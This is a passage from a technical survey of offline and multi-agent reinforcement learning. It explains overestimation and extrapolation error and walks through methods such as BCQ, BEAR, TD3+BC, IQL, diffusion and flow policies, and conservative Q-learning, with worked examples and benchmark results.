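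The number of choices grows much faster when several agents act together. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have almost 9.8 million. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, give an upper bound on the bias for N agents with |A| actions each, assuming independent normal errors with standard deviation σ:

σ√(2N ln|A|).

With five actions per agent, the bound is 2.5σ for two agents and 5.7σ for ten. It grows only with the square root of the number of agents, because the expected maximum of normal errors rises very slowly with the number of errors.

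A growing upper bound does not prove that the bias itself grows, and the errors of joint actions are rarely independent. Many of these methods build the joint value from a separate value for each agent. In the simplest version, the joint value is the sum of the agents' values, so its maximum is the sum of their maxima. If each agent's estimates have independent errors of a fixed size, the biases also add, and the joint value has five times as much bias with ten agents as with two.

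QSIM replaces the maximum with a weighted average of value estimates. The average covers the best joint action and every joint action that differs from it in one agent's choice, which gives 41 candidates for ten agents with five actions each. A separate network learns which actions lead to similar observations, and alternatives that resemble the best action get more weight. The average cannot exceed the highest estimate among the candidates, so it reduces overestimation, but it also lowers the target when the best action really is much better than the alternatives.

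## 2018 to 2020: why Q-learning fails on a fixed dataset

An online agent can correct an overestimate by trying the action, but an offline agent cannot.

In the three-state chain, suppose again that the entry for moving up from S3 is 1.2 instead of 0.81, which has raised Q(S2, down) to 1.08. An online agent in S3 moves up, because the entry for moving down is only 1. It reaches S2 without a reward, and with a step size of 1 the entry for moving up falls to 0.9 × 1.08 = 0.972, so moving down becomes the greedy action again. If the program learns instead from a dataset that contains only downward moves, the entry for moving up stays at 1.2 because no transition updates it. The final policy keeps moving down from S2 and up from S3, and never collects the reward.

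This error differs from the sampling noise behind the roulette results. More records of an action reduce the noise in its estimate, but even a million more records of moving down from S3 would leave the entry for moving up at 1.2.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) uses the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that the dataset covers poorly or not at all. The error can be positive or negative, but taking the maximum over actions tends to select overestimated values.

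This failure can occur even when the data are free of noise and come from an optimal policy. One example has two states and two actions. The optimal policy takes action 1 in the first state, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, and then takes action 0, which gives no reward and leads back to the first. The dataset contains only these two transitions. The learning method estimates an action's value by averaging over stored examples of that action. Since it has only one example of each action, its estimate for a given action is the same in both states.

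With γ = 0.9, the estimates are 5.26 for action 1 and 4.74 for action 0, which are correct for the recorded pairs. In the second state, however, action 1 gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. The agent takes it anyway because 5.26 is higher than 4.74, so its total reward is 1. In this method, the false value affects only the agent's choices. If it were also used in the bootstrap target, as in DQN, the estimates would rise to 10 and 9.

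### Three experiments on Hopper

To see how serious the problem is in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on the simulated robot Hopper with data from another DDPG agent. They used three arrangements:

- In the final buffer experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions. The second agent then learned from everything the first had experienced.
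- In the concurrent experiment, both agents trained side by side for a million steps. Only the first one acted, with less noise, and both learned from its replay buffer.
- In the imitation experiment, a trained expert collected a million transitions for the second agent.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The agent that collected the data learned well, and its value estimates were stable. The other agent's estimates diverged, and it performed far worse in every trial.

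A likely reason is that the two critics make different errors. The first agent tries the actions its critic overrates, so the buffer may never contain the data that would correct the second critic's errors.

The estimates were also highly unstable in the final buffer experiment, even though its dataset was meant to cover many states and actions. They diverged rapidly in the imitation experiment. Almost all the recorded actions there were good, so the data contained little evidence that other actions were worse, and the agent soon stopped acting like the expert.

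Fujimoto and colleagues give three causes of extrapolation error. The first is absent data. An estimate can be arbitrarily wrong if the dataset has no similar examples. The second, which they call model bias, arises when actions have random outcomes. If an action leads to a good state half the time, but the dataset records only two uses and both led there, the program learns as if the action always does. More records of the action reduce this error. The third is training mismatch. A network fits the most common transitions in the dataset best, and these may not be the ones that matter for the policy it is learning. Giving more weight to the relevant transitions can help, but only if the dataset contains them.

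### Is bootstrapping to blame?

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment with Double DQN on 57 Atari games. An active agent played, while a passive agent with different initial parameters trained on the same samples in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training continued.

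To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn effectively except in the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but is not its root cause.

In another version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from new data that the original, now frozen, continued to collect. Its performance still collapsed in most games, so different starting parameters cannot be the whole explanation. Performance also collapsed when the network learned to predict observed returns directly, with no maximum and no bootstrapping in its targets. But the agent still chose the action with the highest predicted return, and predictions for rarely taken actions were sometimes much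 too high. The optimizer's curse therefore remains even when training targets are unbiased.

More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Replacing 10% to 20% of each training sample with data from its own play greatly reduced the gap between the agents, and replacing half eliminated it.

### Maximizing only over recorded actions

If the false values belong to actions missing from the dataset, a program can leave those actions out of the maximum. Batch-constrained Q-learning, the version that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed for tables, uses the ordinary update with a restricted target:

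r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over those a′ for which the dataset contains the pair (s′,a′).

In the three-state chain, the dataset contains no upward move from S3, so the false value of 1.2 never enters a target and the agent never acts on it.

To analyze the method, they first describe what ordinary Q-learning computes from a fixed dataset. It finds the optimal values for a substitute problem, in which each recorded action leads to its next states as often as it did in the data. An unrecorded action ends the episode and pays whatever value the table initially held for it. The difference between a policy's true value and its value in the substitute problem satisfies

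error(s,a) = Σ [p(s′|s,a) − p_data(s′|s,a)] × [r + γV_data(s′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) error(s′).

The sums run over next states s′, p and p_data are the true and recorded transition probabilities, and V_data is the policy's value in the substitute problem. The first sum is the error from the current step, and the second adds the errors from later steps. If the recorded probabilities are correct for every pair the policy visits, the total error is zero.

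In a deterministic problem, a single record of a state-action pair is enough to estimate its transition probabilities correctly. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that batch-constrained Q-learning then finds the best policy that uses only recorded pairs, provided the dataset contains at least one action for every nonterminal next state in it. Datasets made of complete episodes meet this condition.

The learned policy can do better than any recorded episode from the same starting point. Suppose one episode goes from A through C to a dead end, and another goes from B through C to a goal worth 1. The learned policy goes from A through C to the goal, a route that appears in neither episode, and Q-learning correctly assigns the first move a value of 0.9.

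Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the recorded episodes. They conclude that it is always at least as good as the behavior policy, which is slightly too strong if the behavior policy is random, because its best action may by chance be missing from the dataset.

The guarantee does not extend to random outcomes. Suppose in each of 100 states the agent can choose between a certain reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The gamble gives 1 on average. If the dataset contains one record of each choice in each state, the gamble will have given 10 in about ten states, and batch-constrained Q-learning will choose it in those states. Restricting the maximum to recorded actions removes errors about actions missing from the dataset, but it does not remove the maximization bias among the recorded ones.

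### BCQ

A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never meets the same state twice, so its dataset usually contains a single action for each exact state. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning, or BCQ, therefore looks for actions that resemble those recorded in similar states. It chooses an action as follows:

1. A generative model, trained to reproduce the dataset's actions, proposes ten actions for the current state.
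2. A perturbation network shifts each proposal slightly, by at most a fixed amount Φ, toward a higher estimated value.
3. The agent takes the adjusted action that the first of two critics values most.

The generative model is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a recorded action into a short list of random numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the action from the state and those numbers. Given a state and new random numbers, the decoder produces new actions. BCQ keeps these numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 so that the proposed actions stay close to the data.

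Familiar actions can still lead to unfamiliar states. To discourage this, the target combines the two critics in a softer version of TD3's clipped target:

r + γ max over proposals of [λ min(Q₁,Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁,Q₂)], with λ = 0.75.

Suppose the critics' estimates are 10 and 8 for one proposal, and 9 and 8.8 for another. The weighted values are 8.5 and 8.85, so the target uses the second proposal, although the first has the higher average. With independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, this weighting lowers an estimate by 0.28σ on average, half as much as taking the minimum would. Taking the maximum over ten proposals then raises the target.

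The number of proposals and the size of Φ determine how closely BCQ follows the data. With one proposal and Φ = 0, it only imitates the recorded behavior. With unlimited proposals and a Φ that spans the whole range of actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ in the imitation experiment, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable, which is good evidence that unfamiliar actions caused the problem.

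BCQ matched or outperformed the behavior policy in the three original experiments, now extended to two more simulated robots. It did the same in a fourth experiment, which used 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and noisily otherwise. Plain imitation did better than BCQ only when all the data came from an expert. BCQ's value estimates were stable throughout, but after slight changes to its settings, they sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah late in the concurrent experiment.

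### One partly trained Atari agent

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared offline methods on nine Atari games. For each game, they trained a DQN agent for 10 million steps, froze it, and used it to collect 10 million new transitions. The agent acted randomly 20% of the time in four fifths of the episodes and almost never in the rest.

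Three ordinary off-policy methods, DQN, QR-DQN and REM, did poorly. QR-DQN predicts a distribution of returns, and REM trains on random mixtures of many value estimates. QR-DQN did best of the three, but it still generally scored below the noisy agent that had collected the data.

The benchmark also introduced a simpler version of BCQ for games with a small set of actions. A network estimates how likely the behavior policy is to take each action, and the algorithm excludes any action less than 30% as likely as the most likely one. If the probabilities are 60%, 25% and 15%, it excludes only the third action, which is 25% as likely as the first. It then computes the Double DQN target using only the remaining actions.

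This version of BCQ scored highest in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the frozen DQN agent playing without its added noise. The benchmark paper describes this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline learning. The methods that played best also had stable value estimates.

### The entire history of an Atari agent

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results with ordinary methods. They trained DQN five times on each of 60 Atari games and saved all of the roughly 50 million transitions from each run, so the dataset included play from every stage of training.

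Each offline agent's score is on a scale where random play is 0% and the fully trained online DQN is 100%. The table gives median scores over the 60 games, first after as many updates as online DQN and then after five times as many. The last column refers to the longer training.

| Offline method | Same number of updates | Five times as many | Games won against online DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimizer | 74.4% | 83.4% | 17 |
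| DQN, Adam optimizer | 104.6% | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 115.0% | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 103.7% | 123.8% | 49 |

None of these methods keeps the policy close to the data. The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, made a large difference by itself. The online DQN used the original optimizer, so part of the offline methods' advantage over it comes from the Adam optimizer rather than from offline learning. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, Adam improved both the active and passive agents and left the gap between them unchanged.

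The scores also somewhat overstate how well the agents learn offline. Agarwal and colleagues regularly tested each agent in the actual game and reported its best result, although performance began to fall after enough training. Someone with only a dataset could not run these tests to decide when to stop.

### Size, diversity and the choice of algorithm

The replay dataset was five times as large as the benchmark's, but size alone does not explain the different results. Agarwal and colleagues also trained QR-DQN and REM on randomly selected episodes from five games. With 10% of the data, both still performed about as well as fully trained DQN in most of these games. That subset held about 5 million transitions, half as many as the benchmark dataset on which the same methods failed. With 1%, their performance collapsed.

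Even when the dataset covered only the first tenth of DQN's training, QR-DQN and REM outperformed the best policy in it on most games, so the quality of the recorded play does not explain their success either.

The more plausible explanation is that the replay dataset is more diverse. In the benchmark, the same fixed policy usually resumed after a single random action, whereas the replay dataset contains longer sequences of actions from many different policies. It also includes many actions that DQN took because it overestimated their value, along with their disappointing results. An offline network that makes a similar error can learn from those results.

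DDPG failed in the final buffer experiment even though the data were varied, so diverse data are not always enough. When Agarwal and colleagues recreated that experiment on three simulated robots, offline DDPG again did poorly. TD3, which they ran with a lower learning rate, clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data and did about as well as BCQ. Some of the original failure was therefore due to DDPG. They did not repeat the concurrent or imitation experiments, where the data were less varied.

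DDPG can also succeed when the data cover a problem well. Fujimoto and colleagues gave it 5,000 steps of purely random behavior on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both.

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined the effect of the data more systematically, by training 6,750 policies on 150 datasets from six small deterministic environments. It measured coverage by the number of distinct state-action pairs, and quality by the average return of the recorded episodes. DQN, QR-DQN and REM needed high coverage. BCQ and two other methods that keep the policy near the data could also learn from datasets with low coverage but high quality. Replay datasets had a favorable balance of coverage and quality, which may be why so many methods do well on them.

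*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found that offline DQN was unreliable even with near-optimal episodes, and that it improved substantially when the dataset was required to cover more transitions. Because the experiment changed coverage deliberately, it gives more direct evidence of coverage's effect than a correlation across datasets.

For *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected data with agents that explored without a task reward, and added rewards for particular tasks afterward. On these datasets, plain TD3 usually outperformed three methods designed for offline learning. The researchers then mixed this exploratory data with the replay buffer of an agent trained on one task, keeping the total at a million transitions. On new tasks, TD3 did almost as well with 25% exploratory data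 as with 100%.

A version of TD3 that also imitates the recorded actions performed best on the single-task data but did not benefit from the mixture in the same way. Yarats and colleagues suggest that staying close to the data hurts performance when much of it comes from behavior unsuited to the task.

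## 2019 onward: keeping the policy close to the data

BCQ kept its agent near the recorded actions, but in several tests it did little more than imitate them. The methods that followed also use a behavior constraint, a rule or penalty that keeps the learned policy close to actions in the dataset, and they differ mainly in how they define closeness.

### Matching the support instead of the distribution

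Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, began with the way errors accumulate through bootstrapping. Let ζₖ(s,a) be the size of the total error in an action value after k rounds of training, and let δₖ(s,a) be the new error from round k, meaning the amount by which the network misses its own target. Then

ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′)].

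Training reduces the Bellman error δ only for state-action pairs in the dataset. The error can stay large for out-of-distribution actions, and the maximum in the Bellman target then carries it into the values of pairs in the dataset. With γ = 0.99, a new error of 1 in every round can add up to 100. When Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on expert data from HalfCheetah, its value estimates became enormous while its actual returns were negative, and a larger dataset did not help.

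One way to stop the errors is distribution matching, which makes the learned policy choose each action about as often as the behavior policy did. Kumar and colleagues argued that this is stricter than necessary, because a network can estimate an action's value reasonably well wherever the dataset has enough examples of it. They proposed support matching instead, which lets the learned policy choose an action with any frequency if its probability under the behavior policy is at least a threshold ε.

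Suppose a state has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the behavior policy takes the better one 5% of the time. The table gives the best result possible under each rule. The third row uses KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions. A policy that always took the better action would have a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3, from the behavior policy.

| Rule | Highest probability of the better action | Expected value |
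|---|---|---|
| Copy the behavior policy | 5% | 0.05 |
| Shift at most 10 percentage points of probability | 15% | 0.15 |
| Keep the KL divergence at or below 0.5 | 38% | 0.38 |
| Match the support, with ε = 1% | 100% | 1 |
| Match the support, with ε = 10% | 0% | 0 |

Support matching permits the full improvement only if the threshold is low enough, but a low threshold also admits actions with few examples. In 20 records of this state, the better action would appear once on average and would be missing 36% of the time. A bad action that appeared once and happened to be followed by a high reward would be just as eligible.

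Kumar and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a bound. For a set Π of permitted policies, the average error is eventually at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × C(Π) × δ̄ + α(Π)/(1 − γ).

Here δ̄ is an average of the new errors, C(Π) grows as the permitted policies visit states that are rarer in the dataset, and α(Π) is the largest loss the restriction can cause in a single step. Permitting more policies raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π). But the bound is too loose to help choose ε. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the first term is 9,900, so an average error of 0.01 allows a loss of 99 times C(Π), and the proof in the paper's appendix gives twice that.

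Their algorithm, BEAR, can only approximate support matching, since the behavior policy is usually unknown. It trains the actor to maximize the lowest of several critics' estimates while keeping the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) below 0.05. To compute the MMD, BEAR draws a few actions from the actor and a few from a model of the data, then compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between the groups. With many samples, a low MMD would force the actor to match the data's distribution, but simulations showed that with about four or five, a uniform spread over the same range scores about as well as an exact copy, so the actor remains free to favor some of the actions.

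Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on datasets of a million transitions from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. On data from the partly trained policies, BEAR clearly outperformed TD3 and BCQ, and BCQ often scored about the same as plain imitation. TD3 often did well on random data, where no action is out of distribution, but failed on near-optimal data. BCQ showed the opposite pattern, and BEAR learned from both kinds of data.

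A version of BEAR with a KL constraint did well on HalfCheetah but worse than the MMD version on Hopper and Walker2d, even after extensive tuning. This is evidence for matching the support, although the two versions also differ in other ways. BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs, and Kumar and colleagues had no rule for when to stop.

### TD3 with an imitation term

BEAR needs a model of the data, a similarity measure and a threshold. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of this machinery was necessary. Their method, TD3+BC, leaves TD3's critics unchanged and adds one term to the actor's objective. For each recorded state s and action a, the actor π maximizes

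λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The first term favors actions with high estimated values, and the second is an imitation penalty, usually called behavior cloning (the "BC" in the name). The only other change is to rescale each state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If λ were fixed, the balance between the two terms would depend on the size of the rewards, so Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q over the training sample. Suppose that average is 100, the recorded action is 0, and the critic's estimate rises by 20 for each unit increase in the action x. Then λ = 0.025 and the actor maximizes 0.5x − x², which gives x = 0.25. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would leave this result unchanged. With the original rewards and λ fixed at 1, the maximum would be at x = 10, far outside the permitted range of −1 to 1, and the penalty would have little effect.

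Fujimoto and Gu used the locomotion tasks in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets whose scores put random behavior at 0 and an expert at 100. They trained on 15 datasets, from three simulated robots and five levels of data quality, and added up the scores:

| Method | Total score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 595 | – |
| Conservative Q-Learning, rerun | 764 | 4 h 11 min |
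| Fisher-BRC, rerun | 975 | 2 h 12 min |
| TD3+BC | 979 | 39 min |

Fisher-BRC trains a separate generative model of the data, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. Both also change details of the underlying algorithm, such as the network size, and their scores dropped sharply on many datasets when Fujimoto and Gu removed those changes.

The rerun of CQL used the published code but scored below the published results, a gap that other researchers had already noticed. Fujimoto and Gu used the settings from the CQL paper instead of the code's defaults, which performed worse.

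The evidence that TD3+BC is better than CQL is weak. On the nine datasets of intermediate quality, TD3+BC totaled 633 and CQL 432. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, later compared the two on a newer version of the same datasets, using a different implementation of CQL. TD3+BC then totaled 677 and CQL 699, so a lead of 201 points had become a deficit of about 20, small enough to call a tie. TD3+BC still reached that result with a much simpler program.

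TD3+BC failed on most of the AntMaze datasets, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. It scored 79 and 71 on the smallest maze, 11 and 3 on the medium one, and almost nothing on the largest. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete routes, so the agent has to combine parts of different routes.

This failure doesn't rule out imitation penalties in general. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents ReBRAC, which adds several newer design choices to TD3+BC. In *Flow Q-Learning*, Park, Li and Levine (2025) list ReBRAC's average score on AntMaze as 78, compared with 27 for TD3+BC in the earlier tests.

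### Implicit Q-Learning

BEAR and TD3+BC still use the critic's estimate for the actor's action, which may not be in the dataset. Kostrikov and colleagues' Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) uses only recorded actions in its value updates. One network estimates action values Q(s,a). A second estimates a single value V(s) for each state by minimizing a weighted squared difference between Q(s,a) and V(s) over the recorded actions. The weights are τ when Q is higher and 1 − τ when V is higher, as in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, and the resulting V(s) is called an expectile.

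In the two-action state from the earlier example, the better action is worth 1 and makes up 5% of the records. V settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.05 × τ × (1 − V) = 0.95 × (1 − τ) × V.

| τ | V when the better action is 5% of the records | V when it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

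As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the actions that the behavior policy sometimes takes. V can't exceed that maximum because it is a weighted average of the recorded actions' values. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that, with exact values, IQL approaches the best policy within the support of the data in this limit. In practice they used τ = 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for AntMaze, because training becomes harder as τ approaches 1. At those settings, V stays far below the maximum when the best action is rare.

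Applying an expectile directly to the bootstrap targets would overvalue actions with occasional lucky outcomes. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 2 and a one-in-ten chance of 10, the gamble has an expectile of 5 at τ = 0.9, so it would look better than the certain reward.

IQL avoids this by training Q with the ordinary squared error on the target

r + γV(s′).

Q then averages over the random outcomes of each action, which gives 1 for the gamble and 2 for the certain reward. The expectile is used only to combine these two values into V. If both actions appear equally often in the data, V is 1.9, close to the better action's true value of 2.

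The averaging only works if the dataset has enough outcomes. If it contains only one record of the gamble in a state, with a reward of 10, a network that fits this record exactly gives the gamble a value of 10 and the state a value of 9.2. IQL therefore relies on the network to average over similar states. Like batch-constrained Q-learning, IQL does not remove maximization bias among the recorded actions, though it trains V on the lower of two critics' estimates.

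After learning the values, IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions with weights

exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)]).

A larger β favors the better actions more strongly. In the 5% example, a policy flexible enough to fit the weighted data would take the better action about half the time with β = 3, the setting for locomotion, and 99% of the time with β = 10, the setting for AntMaze. The value estimates don't depend on the policy, so errors in the policy cannot affect them.

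IQL can combine parts of different routes because it bootstraps repeatedly. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated this in a small U-shaped maze with one optimal episode and 99 episodes of random movement. A one-step method, which learns the behavior policy's values and then improves on them once, gave values that faded to almost zero far from the goal, while IQL's values closely matched the optimal ones.

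The same difference appeared in the benchmarks. IQL's total of 692 on the nine locomotion datasets was about the same as CQL's, but on AntMaze IQL averaged 63, compared with 51 for CQL, 27 for TD3+BC and 21 for the one-step method. Raising τ improved IQL's AntMaze results, which is consistent with those results depending on approximating the maximum.

### Diffusion models of the data

An imitation penalty can push a policy toward actions that nobody took. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state steer left at −0.5 and half steer right at +0.5. The action with the smallest average squared distance from them is 0, which goes straight ahead. Policies that output a normal distribution have a similar problem, because the distribution has only one peak.

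Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested offline methods on 10,000 two-dimensional actions in four tight clusters, centered 0.8 above, below, left and right of the origin. A normal distribution fitted to these actions is centered on the origin, where there are no data, and has a standard deviation of 0.57 in each direction, compared with 0.05 within a cluster. When the clusters had different average rewards, TD3+BC did not settle on the best one. BCQ placed most of its actions in the diagonal corners between clusters, and BEAR scattered its actions.

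Wang and colleagues replaced the usual policy with a diffusion model. During training, the program adds random noise to recorded actions, and the network learns to predict the noise. To choose an action, the program starts with pure noise and removes some at each of several steps. Different starting noise can lead to different clusters, so the model can represent all four. Their method, Diffusion-QL, also adds a term to the training loss that favors actions with high estimated values, scaled much as in TD3+BC, and it settled on the best cluster.

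Diffusion-QL averaged 88 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 77 for IQL and 75 for TD3+BC. It averaged 70 on AntMaze, compared with 63 for IQL. The scores for the other methods came from earlier publications, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap.

A more controlled test compared diffusion models with the variational autoencoders that BCQ uses. Switching to a diffusion model raised BCQ's average score on three datasets from 105.1 to 106.0. The same switch raised the average from 76.6 to 106.9 under Diffusion-QL's looser objective. BCQ probably depends less on an accurate model because it has a fixed limit on how far it can adjust actions, whereas in Diffusion-QL only the model keeps the policy near the data.

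### Flow policies and scores up to 2026

Improving a diffusion policy requires computing how a change in the network affects the final action through every noise-removal step, which is slow and can be unstable. Flow Q-Learning (FQL), by Park and colleagues, avoids this computation by training two policies.

The first is a flow model, which only imitates. The program draws random noise x₀, picks a point on the straight line from x₀ to a recorded action x₁, and trains the network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. Following the predicted directions in ten small steps then turns new noise z into an action μ_flow(s,z). The second policy μ(s,z) produces an action in a single step, and it minimizes

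−Q(s, μ(s,z)) + α‖μ(s,z) − μ_flow(s,z)‖².

This objective resembles that of TD3+BC, but it compares the policy's action with the flow model's action for the same noise z, rather than with one recorded action. If some values of z lead left and others lead right, the policy can match both without averaging them.

By 2025 the best methods scored so highly on D4RL that it no longer separated them well, so Park and colleagues mainly used OGBench, a harder set of simulated robot tasks. These are success rates in percent. FBRAC uses the same flow model as FQL but trains it directly, through all its steps:

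| OGBench tasks | Imitation | IQL | ReBRAC | FBRAC | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 11 | 53 | 81 | 60 | 79 |
| Giant ant maze | 0 | 4 | 26 | 4 | 9 |
| Ant soccer | 1 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 60 |
| Moving one cube | 5 | 83 | 91 | 79 | 96 |
| Moving two cubes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 29 |
| Average of all 50 tasks | 3 | 23 | 31 | 29 | 44 |

A richer model of the data did not improve scores by itself. FBRAC scored slightly below ReBRAC, which has a simple policy. FQL's advantage over FBRAC comes entirely from how it trains the policy to use the critic. ReBRAC also remained better in the giant maze.

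Scores have since risen. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 68 on six OGBench tasks for a newer one-step flow policy, against 47 for FQL. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses the critic to steer a flow policy only when the agent acts. On one cube task, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for FQL.

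*Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) gives results for four tasks with two cubes. ReBF is the method it introduces, and Value Flows is a slightly older one that uses a flow model to represent the distribution of returns:

| Two-cube task | IQL | FQL | Value Flows | ReBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 61 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 76 | 82 |
| 3 | 0 | 22 | 73 | 93 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 25 |

The small differences in this table deserve little weight. ReBF's scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, which someone with only a dataset could not identify, and its settings were tuned on the second task. Park and colleagues evaluated every method after a fixed number of updates. The large gaps between the 2021 method and the recent ones are harder to explain by checkpoint selection or tuning.

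The newer results also do not isolate the effect of the behavior constraint, because researchers now often combine it with pessimistic value estimates. *Q-Flow* (2026), for example, includes tests in an "advanced" setting that adds both these estimates and more critics. Other papers make the benchmark harder by using less data. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) describes tests on D4RL with only 10,000 transitions per task, because methods are difficult to tell apart on the full datasets.

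### When the data are poor

All these methods can improve on the behavior policy, but poor data can limit the learned policy, sometimes because the dataset lacks the information needed to learn a good one. On D4RL's random datasets, TD3+BC scored 10, 11 and 1 on the three robots, and the rerun of CQL did little better, with 22, 11 and 3.

In other cases the dataset contains good behavior, but the constraint hurts performance. Fujimoto and Gu mixed random and expert transitions in equal parts. On Walker2d, TD3+BC scored 29 on this mixture, while CQL scored 100. They suspected the imitation term caused the low score, because imitation alone also did poorly on Walker2d's expert data. The problem did not appear on Hopper, where both methods scored above 110, or on HalfCheetah, where TD3+BC scored 102 and CQL 73.

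A programmer can loosen the constraint when the data are poor, but must decide how much. Park and colleagues found that FQL's imitation weight α needs tuning for each environment, depending on how far the recorded behavior is from optimal. Fujimoto and Gu suggest increasing the imitation weight if the value estimates diverge and reducing it if the policy performs no better than the behavior policy. Divergence is visible during offline training, but measuring the policy's performance usually requires running it, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

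New experience can remove much of the limit. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) reports that a flow-based method's average success rate across ten groups of OGBench tasks was 53% before further training in the environment and 91% after. In one group, it rose from 12% to 94%.

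## 2020 onward: lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

A behavior constraint limits which actions the policy can choose, but it doesn't correct the critic's false values. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) changed the critic instead. Its method, CQL, lowers the estimated values of actions that the learned policy favors but the dataset rarely contains. An actor trained on these estimates is then less likely to choose such actions.

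### The penalty, term by term

CQL looks for the action values Q that minimize

α(E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_β[Q(s,a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s,a) − y)²].

The squared error at the end is the usual one, which moves Q toward the bootstrap target y for each recorded transition. E_μ[Q] is the average value of actions drawn from μ, a policy close to the one the program is learning, and minimizing it lowers those actions' values. E_β[Q] is the average value of the recorded actions, which come from the behavior policy β. It has a minus sign, so minimizing the loss raises their values. The weight α sets the strength of both effects, which cancel if μ and β are the same.

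With a table, we can solve for each entry separately. If μ and β stand for the probabilities of one action in one state, the part of the objective that involves this action is

α(μ − β)Q + ½β(Q − y)².

The squared error has the weight β because that is how often the action appears in the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives α(μ − β) + β(Q − y) = 0, and therefore

Q = y − α(μ/β − 1).

Suppose a state has a common action and a rare one, the learned policy prefers the rare one, and α = 0.1:

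| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the data, β | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under μ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Target y | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Change, −α(μ/β − 1) | +0.09 | −0.80 |
| New value Q | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The preference reverses, which prevents a mistake if 1.5 was an overestimate but causes one if 1.5 was correct. The formula doesn't depend on the target's accuracy or the amount of data. One record in ten and 100,000 records in a million both give β = 0.1. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant in which the penalty shrinks as records of an action accumulate.

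In the main version of CQL, μ is computed from the critic and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q). Adding a bonus for randomness in μ turns the downward term into log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), a smooth approximation of the maximum. For the values 10 and 15, it equals 15.01. The term therefore pushes down hardest on unfamiliar actions with inflated values. When actions are continuous, CQL estimates the sum from ten random actions and ten from the current policy. These changes add about 20 lines of code to SAC.

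### What CQL bounds

In the example, the average value under μ falls from 1.45 to 0.74, while the average under β stays at 1.05. The changes always average zero under β. Under μ, the average reduction is αD, where

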